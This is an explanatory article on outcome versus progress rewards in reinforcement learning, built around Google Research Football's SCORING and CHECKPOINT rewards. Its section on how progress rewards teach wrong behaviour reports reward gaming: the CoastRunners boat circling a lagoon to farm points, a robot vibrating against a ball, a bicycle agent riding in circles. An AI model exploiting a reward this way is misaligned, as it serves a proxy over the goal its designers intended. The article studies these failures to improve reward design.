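# Sparse and Dense Rewards in Reinforcement Learning: Outcome Rewards, Progress Rewards and Learned Cooperation

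## What are outcome rewards and progress rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error rather than from examples of correct behaviour. The program acts, a rule written by the designer gives it a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that whatever tended to bring reward becomes more likely. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs to play Atari games, Go and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and they also use it in robotics.

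An agent receives an outcome reward only when it achieves the result that defines success, such as a goal or a win. A progress reward is an extra reward for an intermediate step that usually leads towards success, such as moving the ball upfield. Designers add progress rewards to make learning faster, a practice called reward shaping. Outcome rewards specify the aim exactly, but an untrained agent rarely earns one. It can earn progress rewards early, but may then learn to collect them in ways that contribute little to the result.

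### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

The vocabulary comes from the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). *Introducing Google Research Football* (Kurach and Bachem, 2019) announced a free three-dimensional football game for reinforcement learning research, which illustrates most of these terms. In the game, a program controls one player or a whole team against a hand-coded opponent.

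The agent is the program that learns. The state is the situation at one moment, which in this game is mainly the positions and movements of the players and the ball. An action is a move the agent can make. In *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) use the game's default set of 19 actions, which includes running in a given direction, passing and shooting. The agent picks a new action every tenth of a second. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes this rule. An episode is one run from start to finish, either a full match or a short drill such as a corner kick or a counter-attack.

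The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less. The chapter *Reinforcement learning* in Simon Prince's textbook *Understanding Deep Learning* gives the usual definition. If rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action taken at time t, the return from time t is

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + γ³ rₜ₊₄ + …

The discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets how much a reward counts when it comes one step later. Small changes in γ matter a good deal when a program acts ten times a second. With γ = 0.99, a goal ten seconds away (100 steps) is worth about 0.37 of an immediate one, and a goal fifty seconds away is worth less than 0.01. With γ = 0.999, the goal fifty seconds away is worth about 0.61.

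The return that an agent maximises in training can differ from the true objective, which is what the designer wants maximised, measured without any added rewards. Song and colleagues judge every trained team by the share of matches it wins, whichever reward they trained it on. In *Goal output when training with reward shaping wrappers*, Zhou (2020) asked the simulator's developers how to record goals alone when the training reward also rewarded moving the ball forward, since a rising total could come from either goals or ball movement.

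### SCORING and CHECKPOINT

Google Research Football comes with one reward of each kind. The outcome reward, SCORING, gives +1 when the team scores a goal and −1 when it concedes one.

CHECKPOINT is the progress reward, which researchers add to SCORING. It divides the approach to the opponent's goal into ten regions, each closer to the goal than the last. The team earns +0.1 the first time it holds the ball in each region during an episode, so carrying the ball back and forth across a boundary earns nothing more. The ten rewards add up to 1, the value of one goal. If the team scores before collecting all ten, it also receives the remaining ones. Otherwise, a long-range goal would earn less than one scored after carrying the ball through every region.

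The table adds up the rewards, without discounting, for a few possible episodes.

| What happens in the episode | SCORING alone | SCORING plus CHECKPOINT |
|---|---|---|
| No goals, and the team never holds the ball in any region | 0 | 0 |
| No goals, but the team reaches six regions | 0 | 0.6 |
| The team reaches four regions, then scores from a distance | 1 | 2 |
| The team reaches all ten regions, then scores | 1 | 2 |
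| The team reaches all ten regions, never scores and concedes once | −1 | 0 |

The first goal in an episode always raises the CHECKPOINT total to its maximum, however it is scored, and each later goal earns only +1. With CHECKPOINT added, a 0–1 defeat with enough attacking earns as much as a goalless draw with none, which is a small example of the distortion that progress rewards can introduce.

### How often a reward comes, and what it pays for

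A reward is sparse if it is almost always zero and dense if it gives feedback often. People often use "sparse reward" to mean an outcome reward and "dense reward" to mean a progress reward, but how often a reward gives feedback is separate from what it rewards. A program that balances a pole and earns a point for every moment the pole stays upright has a dense outcome reward, because keeping the pole up is the whole task. A football reward for winning a corner kick would be a progress reward but still quite sparse.

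Sparsity also depends on the agent's skill. Goals are rare for a team that moves at random but fairly common for one that has learned to attack, so the same SCORING rule gives a skilled agent much more feedback than a novice.

"Dense" is a relative term, and a reward described as dense can still be zero on most time steps. In the simulator's discussion group, Januszewski (2020), in *What are possible rewards when checkpoints are enabled?*, counted the rewards an agent received with CHECKPOINT switched on. The agent acted at random in 32 short episodes of a very easy drill, in which a player starts with the ball close to an empty goal. The reward was zero on 2,474 of the 2,510 time steps, or about 98.6 per cent. Five of the other 36 steps included a goal.

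The added reward looks far more useful when counted by episode. Twenty-one of the payments were of 0.9, which the agent receives when it first holds the ball close enough to goal to collect nine regions at once. Four were of 2, which a goal pays when the agent has not yet collected any of the ten regions. An episode can contain at most one of these payments, so at least 25 of the 32 episodes gave the agent something to learn from, compared with five that contained a goal.

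In the football literature, "dense" has an even narrower meaning. Song and colleagues compare a "Sparse" reward, which is SCORING alone, with a "Dense" reward, which is SCORING plus CHECKPOINT. Moving from one to the other changes both how often feedback arrives and what is rewarded, so a difference in results cannot by itself show which change was responsible.

The CHECKPOINT reward in the code, which is the one agents learn from, also differs slightly from its definition. Januszewski had posted the figures because some looked wrong. From the same starting position, running forward earned 0.9 immediately, while running in certain other directions earned it only occasionally. Anton Raichuk, one of the developers, traced the fault to timing. The simulator checks who has the ball once every 100 milliseconds, and if a player receives and releases it between two checks, the simulator gives no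 reward. Fixing this would have required releasing a new version of the simulator and rerunning all the published experiments, and Raichuk was inclined to leave things as they were. The effect is probably minor, since the team can still receive the missing reward at its next touch in the same area or when it scores.

### From animal training to robots

Animal trainers were the first to reward progress. In 1943 the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to knock a small ball down a toy bowling alley by hand-delivering rewards for behaviour that came closer and closer to the full act. Peterson tells the story in *The World's First Look at Shaping* and traces the first printed use of the word "shaping" to Skinner's 1951 article *How to Teach Animals*. Skinner's *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) describes how to teach a pigeon to peck a spot on a wall. The trainer first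 gives food when the bird turns slightly towards the spot, then only when it moves towards it, then only for positions nearer and nearer, and finally only when its beak touches the spot. A hungry bird usually learns this in two or three minutes, whereas a trainer who waited for a complete peck might wait hours, days or weeks. Skinner's trainer stops rewarding each early step once the bird has mastered it, so that by the end only the outcome earns food, whereas CHECKPOINT keeps rewarding the same ten steps in every episode, however good the team becomes.

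The roboticist Maja Matarić applied a version of the idea to teams of learning robots in the 1990s, in the conference paper *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994) and at greater length in a doctoral thesis, *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior* (1994). Up to four wheeled robots had to find small pucks and carry them home. Matarić rewarded them for events, such as grasping a puck or dropping it at home, and added what the thesis calls progress estimators, which give rewards while a behaviour is still going on. Once a robot had picked up a puck, one estimator gave it a positive reward for moving nearer home, a negative one for moving away, and nothing for standing still. The estimators also ended any behaviour that was making no progress, so that the robot would try another. They reduced the effect of luck too. Without them, a robot that happened to enter the home area while avoiding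 an obstacle would have learned that avoiding obstacles is the way to get home.

Matarić tested three arrangements, each in twenty fifteen-minute trials, and compared what the robots learned with a policy worked out by hand. Robots rewarded only for delivering a puck learned at most a third of that policy. Those rewarded for several events learned about 60 per cent on average, and those that also had progress estimators learned at least two thirds. The delivery-only robots also used a different learning algorithm, so the reward may not account for the whole gap between them and the others. The other two arrangements shared an algorithm, so the gain between them is better evidence for the estimators, though the estimators may have helped by interrupting the robots as well as by rewarding them.

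### What changes when several agents learn together

In the simplest football experiments, one program controls whichever player is most involved and the simulator's own rules move the others, so there is only one learner. Song and colleagues study a harder setup in which each outfield player is a separate agent. They treat it as a multi-agent Markov game, in which each agent picks an action at every step, the next state depends on all the actions together, and each agent receives a reward. A single program could in principle choose for every player, which would again leave only one learner, but with ten outfield players and 19 actions each, it would have to choose among about six trillion joint actions ten times a second.

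When agents learn separately, the designer must decide who receives each reward. *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (Balch, 1999) distinguishes a local reward, which each robot receives for its own behaviour, from a global reward, which every robot on the team receives at the same time. In football, these would be an individual reward for the player who acted and a team reward for all teammates. This choice is independent of the choice between outcome and progress rewards. A designer could give +1 for a goal to the whole team or only to the scorer, and could do the same with 0.1 for reaching a new region.

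A team reward makes credit assignment harder. With a single agent, the learning algorithm already has to work out which of many earlier actions led to a goal, and with a team it also has to work out which agents contributed. Suppose a midfielder passes to a striker, who scores while a defender has wandered out of position. All three receive +1, so the algorithm also makes the defender's wandering slightly more likely. Over many episodes this error should average out, because the defender will also wander before conceded goals, but the averaging takes longer with more players and fewer goals.

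Individual rewards avoid much of this confusion, but they often give a player nothing for useful teamwork. Matarić encountered this problem with the robots, which got in each other's way. Yielding to another robot would have helped the group, but a robot that learns only from its own rewards has little reason to learn this. Likewise, a football player rewarded only individually has little reason to make a run that draws a defender away.

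Teammates also change as they learn. The simulator's built-in opponent follows fixed rules, so an agent can treat it as part of the environment, but it can't do the same with a learning teammate. A pass into space may fail early in training because nobody runs onto it, then succeed a million steps later because a teammate now does. What the passer learned from the early failures is then out of date. In Matarić's experiments, robots generally took longer to settle on a policy when more of them were learning at once, and the delay was worst for parts of the task that had no progress estimator, such as searching for pucks. The exception was learning to spread out, which robots did faster when there were more of them because they had more chances to practise.

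## Why is it hard to learn from goals alone?

An agent rewarded only for goals faces three difficulties. The first is exploration, because a beginner may never score, and then every action looks equally good. The second is credit assignment, because when the agent does score, any of hundreds of earlier actions might have helped. The third is noise. Luck plays a large part in any one goal, so a single episode gives only noisy evidence of whether an action was good, and the algorithm needs many episodes to average the luck out.

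### Ten correct moves in a row

Suppose an agent must make ten correct moves in a row to reach a goal. At each step it has three moves to choose from, only one of which is correct, and a wrong move ends the episode. An untrained agent choosing at random reaches the goal with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or once in 59,049 episodes on average. Even after that many episodes, there is a 37 per cent chance that it has never reached the goal. Until it does, every return is zero, so the returns don't show which moves are better.

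If the agent also gets a small reward for each correct move, and learns a move permanently the first time it earns that reward, it needs three tries on average to find each move, or 30 tries for all ten. These take about 21 episodes on average, because an agent that finds a new move can try the next one in the same episode. If the goal needed twenty moves, the agent with progress rewards would need about twice as many episodes, while the agent without them would reach the goal about once in 3.5 billion episodes.

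Researchers use tasks of this kind, called chains, to test exploration methods. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes the two-action version, where an agent that acts at random reaches the end of a chain of N states with probability 2^−(N−1).

The example rests on three idealisations:

- **Learning is instant.** Real algorithms adjust the policy a little at a time and need many successes. This slows both agents, but repeated successes are cheap for the agent with progress rewards and very expensive for the other.
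- **Failure ends the episode.** A football team can lose the ball and win it back, and many different sequences of moves lead to a goal. The example therefore exaggerates how rarely a beginner scores.
- **Advancing is always right.** In football the best move is sometimes a pass backwards, which a reward for advancing would discourage. The example leaves out this cost of progress rewards.

It also assumes that learning one move doesn't help with the next. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) points out that if the same action is right everywhere in a chain, a neural network can easily learn to choose it everywhere and suddenly solve the whole task. The task stays hard only if the right action varies randomly from state to state.

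Most real tasks are much easier than the worst case. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) worked out every state and reward in 155 tasks from standard benchmarks, including shortened Atari games. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps of training, yet two common algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million. In about two-thirds of the 155 tasks, the action that works best when all later moves are random is also the best action for a perfect player, so an agent can find the right action by playing randomly and comparing the results. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, solved 80 of the 104 tasks with this property and only 15 of the other 51.

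Laidlaw and colleagues also compare three artificial tasks. If only one complete sequence of moves earns a reward, the task is as hard as the worst case. If every correct move earns a point, the task is easy, and it stays about as easy if the agent receives all its points at the end of the episode. So the ten-move task is hard mainly because nine correct moves earn the same reward as none. Delaying the reward would matter much less if partial success earned something.

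### Which action earned the goal?

Every move in the ten-move task was necessary, so crediting all ten is correct. But a football player takes 600 actions in the minute before a goal, and perhaps only a handful of them contributed to the goal.

Algorithms usually approach this by estimating two quantities, which *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out. The value v(s) is the average return from state s onwards under the current policy, and q(s, a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a there. Their difference is the advantage:

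A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s)

An action with a positive advantage is better than the agent's average behaviour in that state, and training makes it more likely. But the algorithm has to learn to estimate advantages from the same rare goals, so its estimates take longer to become useful. *MIRA* (2026) uses limited guidance from a language model to adjust the advantages directly. With this adjustment, the agent's own estimates began to make a difference between training iterations 81 and 113, compared with iteration 131 without it.

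An action's value also depends on what the agent does afterwards. The survey gives the example of a key, which is useless to an agent that has not learned to open the door. Similarly, a good pass to a striker who cannot yet shoot leads to no more goals than a bad one, so the passer cannot learn from goals alone until the striker improves. With a progress reward for the pass, the players can learn the two skills in either order.

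Noise slows learning further, because most of the variation in returns comes from what happens after an action rather than from the action itself. Suppose a certain pass raises the chance of scoring in an episode from 10 to 11 per cent. The algorithm needs about 7,500 episodes with the pass and 7,500 without it for that difference to be twice its standard error. If the same pass raises the chance of reaching the next region of the pitch from 50 to 60 per cent, about 200 of each are enough. Rewarding that progress speeds up learning to score only if reaching the region leads to more goals.

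Many algorithms reduce the noise by bootstrapping, which means adding up rewards for only part of the episode and using the estimated value of the state reached in place of the rest. Any error in that estimate carries over into the result, and before the first goals the estimate contains almost no information.

### What discounting does to a distant goal

Lowering the discount factor γ also reduces noise, because luck in the distant future counts for less, but it makes distant goals count for less too. A common measure of how far ahead a discounted agent looks is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). This is also the total discounted value of receiving a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.993, the effective horizon is 1/0.007, or about 143 steps.

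| Steps until the goal | Share of its value that counts now (γ = 0.993) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 70% |
| 143 | 37% |
| 500 | 3% |
| 3,000 | less than a billionth |

A full match in Google Research Football lasts 3,000 steps, so at kick-off the agent has almost no incentive to prepare for anything after the first minute.

A goal discounted to 3 per cent of its full value could still guide learning if nothing else affected the return, but nearer events, including progress rewards, keep much more of their value and add random variation. A CHECKPOINT reward of 0.1 that is 50 steps away is worth 0.07 now, more than twice as much as the full goal reward 500 steps away. Progress rewards therefore give the agent something to aim at within its horizon, but a badly chosen one can outweigh the goal for the same reason. Raising γ to 0.999 extends the horizon to 1,000 steps, but each return then includes random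 variation from a much longer stretch of play.

### A task where the sparse reward was only slower

When these difficulties are mild, the only drawback of an outcome reward may be slower learning. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Oppliger, Stifter et al., 2026) trains an agent to line up a crystal with an X-ray beam, a job that usually needs an experienced person. The agent sees the pattern of spots that the scattered X-rays make on a detector, then turns the crystal by up to ten degrees about each of two axes. It earns +100 if it brings a suitable axis of the crystal to within five degrees of the beam in at most 50 turns.

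The dense version of the reward adds a payment after each turn t:

Rₜ = 100 (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) / (d₀ √t)

Here dₜ is the current angle between the crystal and the nearest target, and d₀ is the angle at the start. Turning closer to the target earns a positive reward, turning away earns a negative one, and the √t makes early progress worth more. The sparse version instead gives −1 for every turn. Strictly, this reward isn't almost always zero, but it is the same whichever way the agent turns, so it doesn't indicate which direction is better.

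Oppliger and colleagues compared sparse and dense rewards on simulated cubic crystals, with five training runs for each. The agents with the sparse reward learned more slowly but performed equally well by the end of training.

Several features of the task probably helped. A cubic crystal has several equivalent axes, so random turning should find a target now and then. An episode lasts at most 50 turns, which is well within the effective horizon of 100 that follows from the γ of 0.99 Oppliger and colleagues used. A football match is about twenty times as long as the horizon in the earlier example, so this result gives little reason to expect similar success in football.

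### Other ways to deal with sparse rewards

Designers have other remedies besides progress rewards. Exploration bonuses reward the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. They would work well in the ten-move task, where the only new states lie ahead, but they work less well where there are many new states that don't help. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent keeps watching random images because it can't predict them. *SLOPE* (2026) tested two shaping methods that encourage general exploration and found that they did reasonably well on simple tasks, such as poking a cube, but much worse on complex ones. Human demonstrations can show the agent where the reward is, though Reboul and Halconruy (2025) note in *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* that this takes a lot of human input. Another method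 relabels failed attempts with the goals they did reach, so that a robot arm that misses one position still learns how to reach another. This suits tasks with many interchangeable goals better than football, where learning to reproduce a shot that missed does little to help the agent score. Curricula, which start with something easier, are covered in "Should training start with progress rewards and end with outcome rewards?".

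### When does shaping reduce the data needed?

Theorists have studied whether shaping leaves the best policy unchanged more than whether it makes the task easier to learn. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the field and separates these two questions. The first has established answers, but the second has only limited ones that apply to particular methods.

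The best-known answer to the second comes from Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*. They assume that the designer can supply a rough value Ṽ(s) for each state that is accurate to within a known factor β:

Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ β Ṽ(s)

V*(s) is the return a perfect player would get from that state. The algorithm builds on UCBVI, a standard method that gives rarely tried actions a bonus, so they look promising until experience shows otherwise. It shrinks the bonus where the rough values Ṽ(s) are low and caps the estimated value of each state at β Ṽ(s).

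This cap lets the agent ignore parts of the task. Suppose that going left leads to a state whose cap is lower than what the agent could get by going right. After a few tries the estimate for going left falls too low, the agent stops going left, and it never has to explore the states that lie only in that direction. Let S be the number of states that the rough values cannot rule out in this way. Gupta and colleagues prove a limit on the regret, which is the total return lost over T episodes compared with a perfect player. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its main term is proportional to

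H β Ṽₘₐₓ √(S · A · T)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, Ṽₘₐₓ is the largest rough value and A is the number of actions. Ruling out the other states adds a cost that grows only with the logarithm of T. Dividing by T gives the average loss per episode, and it follows that the number of episodes needed to bring this below a given level is proportional to S. By this measure, shaping that rules out half of a maze halves the data needed.

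Their simulations fit this account. Shaping greatly helped in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and everything on one side is irrelevant. It helped much less in a single corridor, where there is only one way to go. Inaccurate values did little harm in an open grid but slowed learning considerably in corridors, which have few routes to the goal.

Many situations on a football pitch are not worth exploring, so the theory gives some reason to expect large savings there. But it doesn't directly cover CHECKPOINT, because the rough values guide a specialised exploration method rather than being added to the reward. Gupta and colleagues also made their rough values by distorting the true ones, which nobody has for an unsolved task. Reboul and Halconruy remove that requirement by learning upper and lower limits on the values from recorded data. In small artificial tasks, their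 method had lower regret than UCBVI and earlier approaches. Their proof assumes that the recordings cover every state, though, and such recordings are hard to get when the goal is hard to reach.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a theory meant for ordinary algorithms. It measures a task's difficulty by roughly how many steps ahead an agent must search exhaustively before random play is enough to identify the best action. They call this number the effective horizon, a name also used for the unrelated quantity 1/(1 − γ). Across 77 shaped versions of 33 small grid tasks, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in training data needed was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, another common algorithm. The correlations for an older measure were 0.20 and 0.70, so neither measure reliably predicts how much a given progress reward will help. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance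 in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the approach to tasks that involve chance.

### Frequent rewards that do not help

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, argue that how often a reward arrives is the wrong thing to measure. They study tasks in which the agent cannot see the whole state and has to remember what it has observed. They represent each reward by a reward machine, a simple automaton that follows the agent's observations and actions and pays out accordingly, and they define two kinds of density:

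- **Structurally dense:** every machine that reproduces the expected return must also keep track of all the history that matters for the task. If some machine can reproduce it with less, or no machine can reproduce it at all, the reward is structurally sparse.
- **Potentially dense:** an agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward could not do better with the help of a potential function, the kind of shaping that "When does shaping leave the goal unchanged?" explains. If it could, the reward is potentially sparse.

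If a reward is dense in both senses, always taking the highest immediate reward is provably optimal. This theorem is about the task and does not guarantee that a particular algorithm will learn it.

One of their test tasks has an invisible path that the agent must find by trial and error. A wrong step sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same, so the agent can succeed by remembering where it went wrong. A reward for reaching the end is structurally sparse, because a machine can give it without keeping a record of the path. Malegaonkar and colleagues tried four rewards with several kinds of neural-network memory, in ten runs each. The table gives the success rates for two kinds of memory, RetNet and GRU.

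| Reward | RetNet | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the end only | 16% | 14% |
| With a payment for progress along the path | 75% | 31% |
| With a small payment for re-entering known squares | 7% | 3% |
| With a small charge for stepping off the path | 0% | 0% |

The rewards for progress and for re-entering squares were matched in frequency, but the progress reward greatly improved learning over the end reward alone, while the re-entry reward made it worse. GRU gained much less than RetNet from the progress reward, so a good progress reward does not make up for a network's poor memory of the path.

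The penalty for stepping off the path doesn't change the best policy, because an agent that has learned the path never incurs it. But an agent that hasn't learned the path can find it only by making mistakes, and the agents learned to stay on squares they had already found to be safe. Adding an exploration bonus brought RetNet back up to at least 55 per cent. Five-a-side football agents also play too cautiously, as "Which reward works better in Google Research Football?" describes.

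## How can a progress reward teach the wrong behaviour?

The penalty for stepping off the invisible path slowed learning but did not change the best policy. When other added rewards do change the best policy, more training can make an agent worse at the real task, because it moves the agent towards a policy the designer never wanted.

A progress reward can teach three main wrong behaviours: collecting the same reward repeatedly, staying where the reward is instead of finishing the task, and choosing a small certain reward over a good chance of a large one. CHECKPOINT, the football progress reward, guards well against repetition and waiting but can still make a team too cautious.

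### Going in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it received rewards on the roughly half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the rest. In some later retellings, the circles are around the goal instead.

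Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to four positions in a row, with a goal at the end. The agent loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move forward. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so stepping back and then forward again gains 1 point and returns the agent to the same position. Without discounting, repeating this before finishing always increases the total reward, so the agent never finishes.

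Discounting can break the loop. Next to the goal, with γ = 0.99, delaying the 100 points by two steps reduces their value by about 2 points, which is more than the extra round trip earns, so the agent finishes. With γ = 0.999, the delay reduces their value by only 0.2 points, and the agent keeps going back and forth. A high discount factor helps an agent learn from distant goals, but it also makes loops like this one more rewarding. Subtracting 3 points for each move back is more reliable, because a round trip then earns nothing extra. The section "When does shaping leave the goal unchanged?" develops this idea.

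The most famous loop comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming that it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

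The points for the targets were already part of the game, and the researchers had not added them. But the points worked like a progress reward, because a boat on the normal course passes targets on its way to the finish. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the case as an example of badly designed shaping. Similar problems arise when language models earn rewards for individual reasoning steps, as "Does the same trade-off appear in training language models?" describes.

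### Staying at the ball

In the best-known football example, a robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) attributes the story to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which traced several well-known shaping failures to a single mathematical cause. Retellings usually describe the robot in one sentence and give no figures, so the story shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

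Vibrating is a loop too, but the robot can repeat it very quickly without going anywhere, so even a tiny reward per touch can add up to more than the reward for a goal. Suppose a goal earns 1, a touch earns 0.01, the robot can touch the ball five times a second, and a good attack takes 30 seconds to score. In those 30 seconds, a robot that stands and vibrates earns 1.5, while one that attacks earns 1 for the goal and a little more for the few touches along the way. Making the reward for a touch smaller helps only if the designer also knows how many touches the robot can make in that time.

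### Preferring a small, certain reward

An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour without repeating anything, if the progress reward is certain and the outcome is not. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example, although in it the agent also receives the small reward repeatedly. The agent lives in a grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. Its task score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on every step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again.

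One expert in Booth and colleagues' study wrote a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and −0.05 for being both. The 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty is a progress reward for drinking, since the agent must drink before it can eat. When the food and water are in opposite corners, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and never eat. Even in the smaller of the study's two grids, the walk to the food takes nine steps, and the agent has only a 39 per cent chance of arriving without becoming thirsty. An agent that sets out therefore risks a long walk back at −0.05 per step, when it could have earned a steady 0.5 per step by staying at the water.

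When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, the same reward led to the right behaviour. A designer who tested the reward only in that layout would not have noticed the fault. The expert had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest a way to detect this kind of distortion before training. The designer calculates the indifference point, the chance of success at which a risky choice and a safe one are worth the same under the reward. If a sensible person would require a much higher or much lower chance of success before taking the risk, the reward needs changing.

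### Dribble or pass?

The same test works for CHECKPOINT. Suppose a team is playing a short drill that ends when it scores or loses the ball. It has already collected six of the ten checkpoint rewards, and the player with the ball has two choices:

- **Dribble on.** The player certainly collects the other four rewards, then scores with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses the ball.
- **Pass to a free teammate.** The teammate scores with probability 0.3 and otherwise loses the ball without collecting anything more.

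If only goals count, dribbling is worth 0.1 and passing is worth 0.3, so the player should pass. With CHECKPOINT added and no discounting, dribbling is worth 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. A goal from the pass earns 1 plus the four uncollected rewards, which total 0.4, so passing is worth 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42. The agent therefore learns to dribble, and the team scores a third as often as it would by passing.

If only goals are rewarded, the pass is worth making when it leads to a goal more than 10 per cent of the time. With CHECKPOINT, that threshold rises to about 36 per cent (0.5/1.4). The distortion shrinks as the team collects more of the checkpoint rewards. If only one is left and the chance of scoring after a dribble is the same, the threshold is about 18 per cent, and if none are left it is 10 per cent again.

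Three of the CHECKPOINT rules in *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) limit the damage. First, the team can collect each reward only once per episode, so it gains nothing by circling or standing still with the ball. Second, the rewards add up to no more than the value of one goal, which limits how much they can distort a choice. Third, a team that scores receives any rewards it has not yet collected, which makes a risky pass more attractive. Without this third rule, the pass would be worth only 0.3, and dribbling's advantage would grow from 0.08 to 0.2.

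Together, these rules ensure that in a one-goal drill a failed attack earns at most half as much as a successful one. *ELLA* (2021), which rewards an agent for completing simple instructions on the way to a complex one, sizes its rewards to get a similar guarantee. But the guarantee only compares failed attacks with successful ones, and the player has to choose between dribbling and passing before knowing whether the attack will succeed. A failed dribble earns 0.4 more than a failed pass, and because most attempts fail, that difference outweighs the reward for the extra goals that passing produces.

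Smaller checkpoint rewards would correct the choice in this example. At 0.05 per checkpoint, dribbling is worth 0.3 and passing 0.36, and passing remains better for any checkpoint reward below about 0.07. However, smaller rewards give a weaker signal to a beginner that never scores, and the limit might be lower in another situation.

### Why a full match is different

A full match does not end when the team loses the ball. If the pass fails, the team can win the ball back and collect the four missing rewards later. Suppose it is certain to do so before the match ends, and its other prospects are the same after a failed dribble as after a failed pass. The team then collects the 0.4 whichever choice the player makes, so the choice depends only on the goals.

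| Reward and setting | Dribble | Pass | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals alone | 0.10 | 0.30 | Pass |
| CHECKPOINT, drill ends when the ball is lost | 0.50 | 0.42 | Dribble |
| The same, without the payment of uncollected rewards on scoring | 0.50 | 0.30 | Dribble |
| The same drill under the normal rules, with checkpoints worth 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.36 | Pass |
| CHECKPOINT, full match in which the team collects the rest later | 0.50 | 0.70 | Pass |

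The first goal also gives the team any remaining checkpoint rewards, so in a match with five goals CHECKPOINT has no direct effect on play after the first, whereas in a one-goal drill it affects the whole episode.

Discounting brings some of the distortion back, because later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.993, the pass remains the better choice only if the team expects to collect the missing rewards within about 178 steps, or 18 seconds. A weak team that rarely wins the ball back is therefore more likely to learn to dribble, even in a full match.

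These figures show what an agent would prefer if it learned its reward perfectly. They do not show that CHECKPOINT makes real agents worse, because an agent without it may never learn to reach the position where the choice arises. The section "Which reward works better in Google Research Football?" compares trained teams.

### How people design rewards

Designers often add progress rewards, usually without a guarantee that the aim stays the same. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They judged that 13 used reward shaping and another two arguably did. The added terms rewarded behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking other vehicles or not changing lanes. Each is usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving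 away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for faults in a reward. The first three test whether it contains unsafe shaping, whether it ranks two drives as people would, and whether it sets a reasonable level of risk. Most of the driving reward functions they examined failed, and on some checks all of them did. These results depend partly on judgement, because a driving reward combines many aims and it is not always clear which terms measure good driving and which only hint at how to achieve it.

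Shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, so it can look like a success when it isn't. *NFQ2.0* (2025) describes this trade-off in a task where a cart has to balance a pole. With shaping, the agents found good policies by episode 70, while without it they had trouble finding the target position at all. Yet if the aim is to reach that position as quickly as possible, the paper still describes a simple time penalty as the most appropriate reward, because shaping can bias the final policy.

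Booth and colleagues studied how people design rewards. In a survey of 24 experts, 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. The researchers then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to produce the best agent they could in Hungry Thirsty. Participants chose the reward, the learning algorithm and its settings.

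All the available algorithms could learn from the task score alone, but 97 per cent of participants still shaped the reward. When the food and water were close together, 83 per cent of participants' submitted rewards led to the right policy, but only 47 per cent worked for every layout. The other 53 per cent of participants had specified the wrong task.

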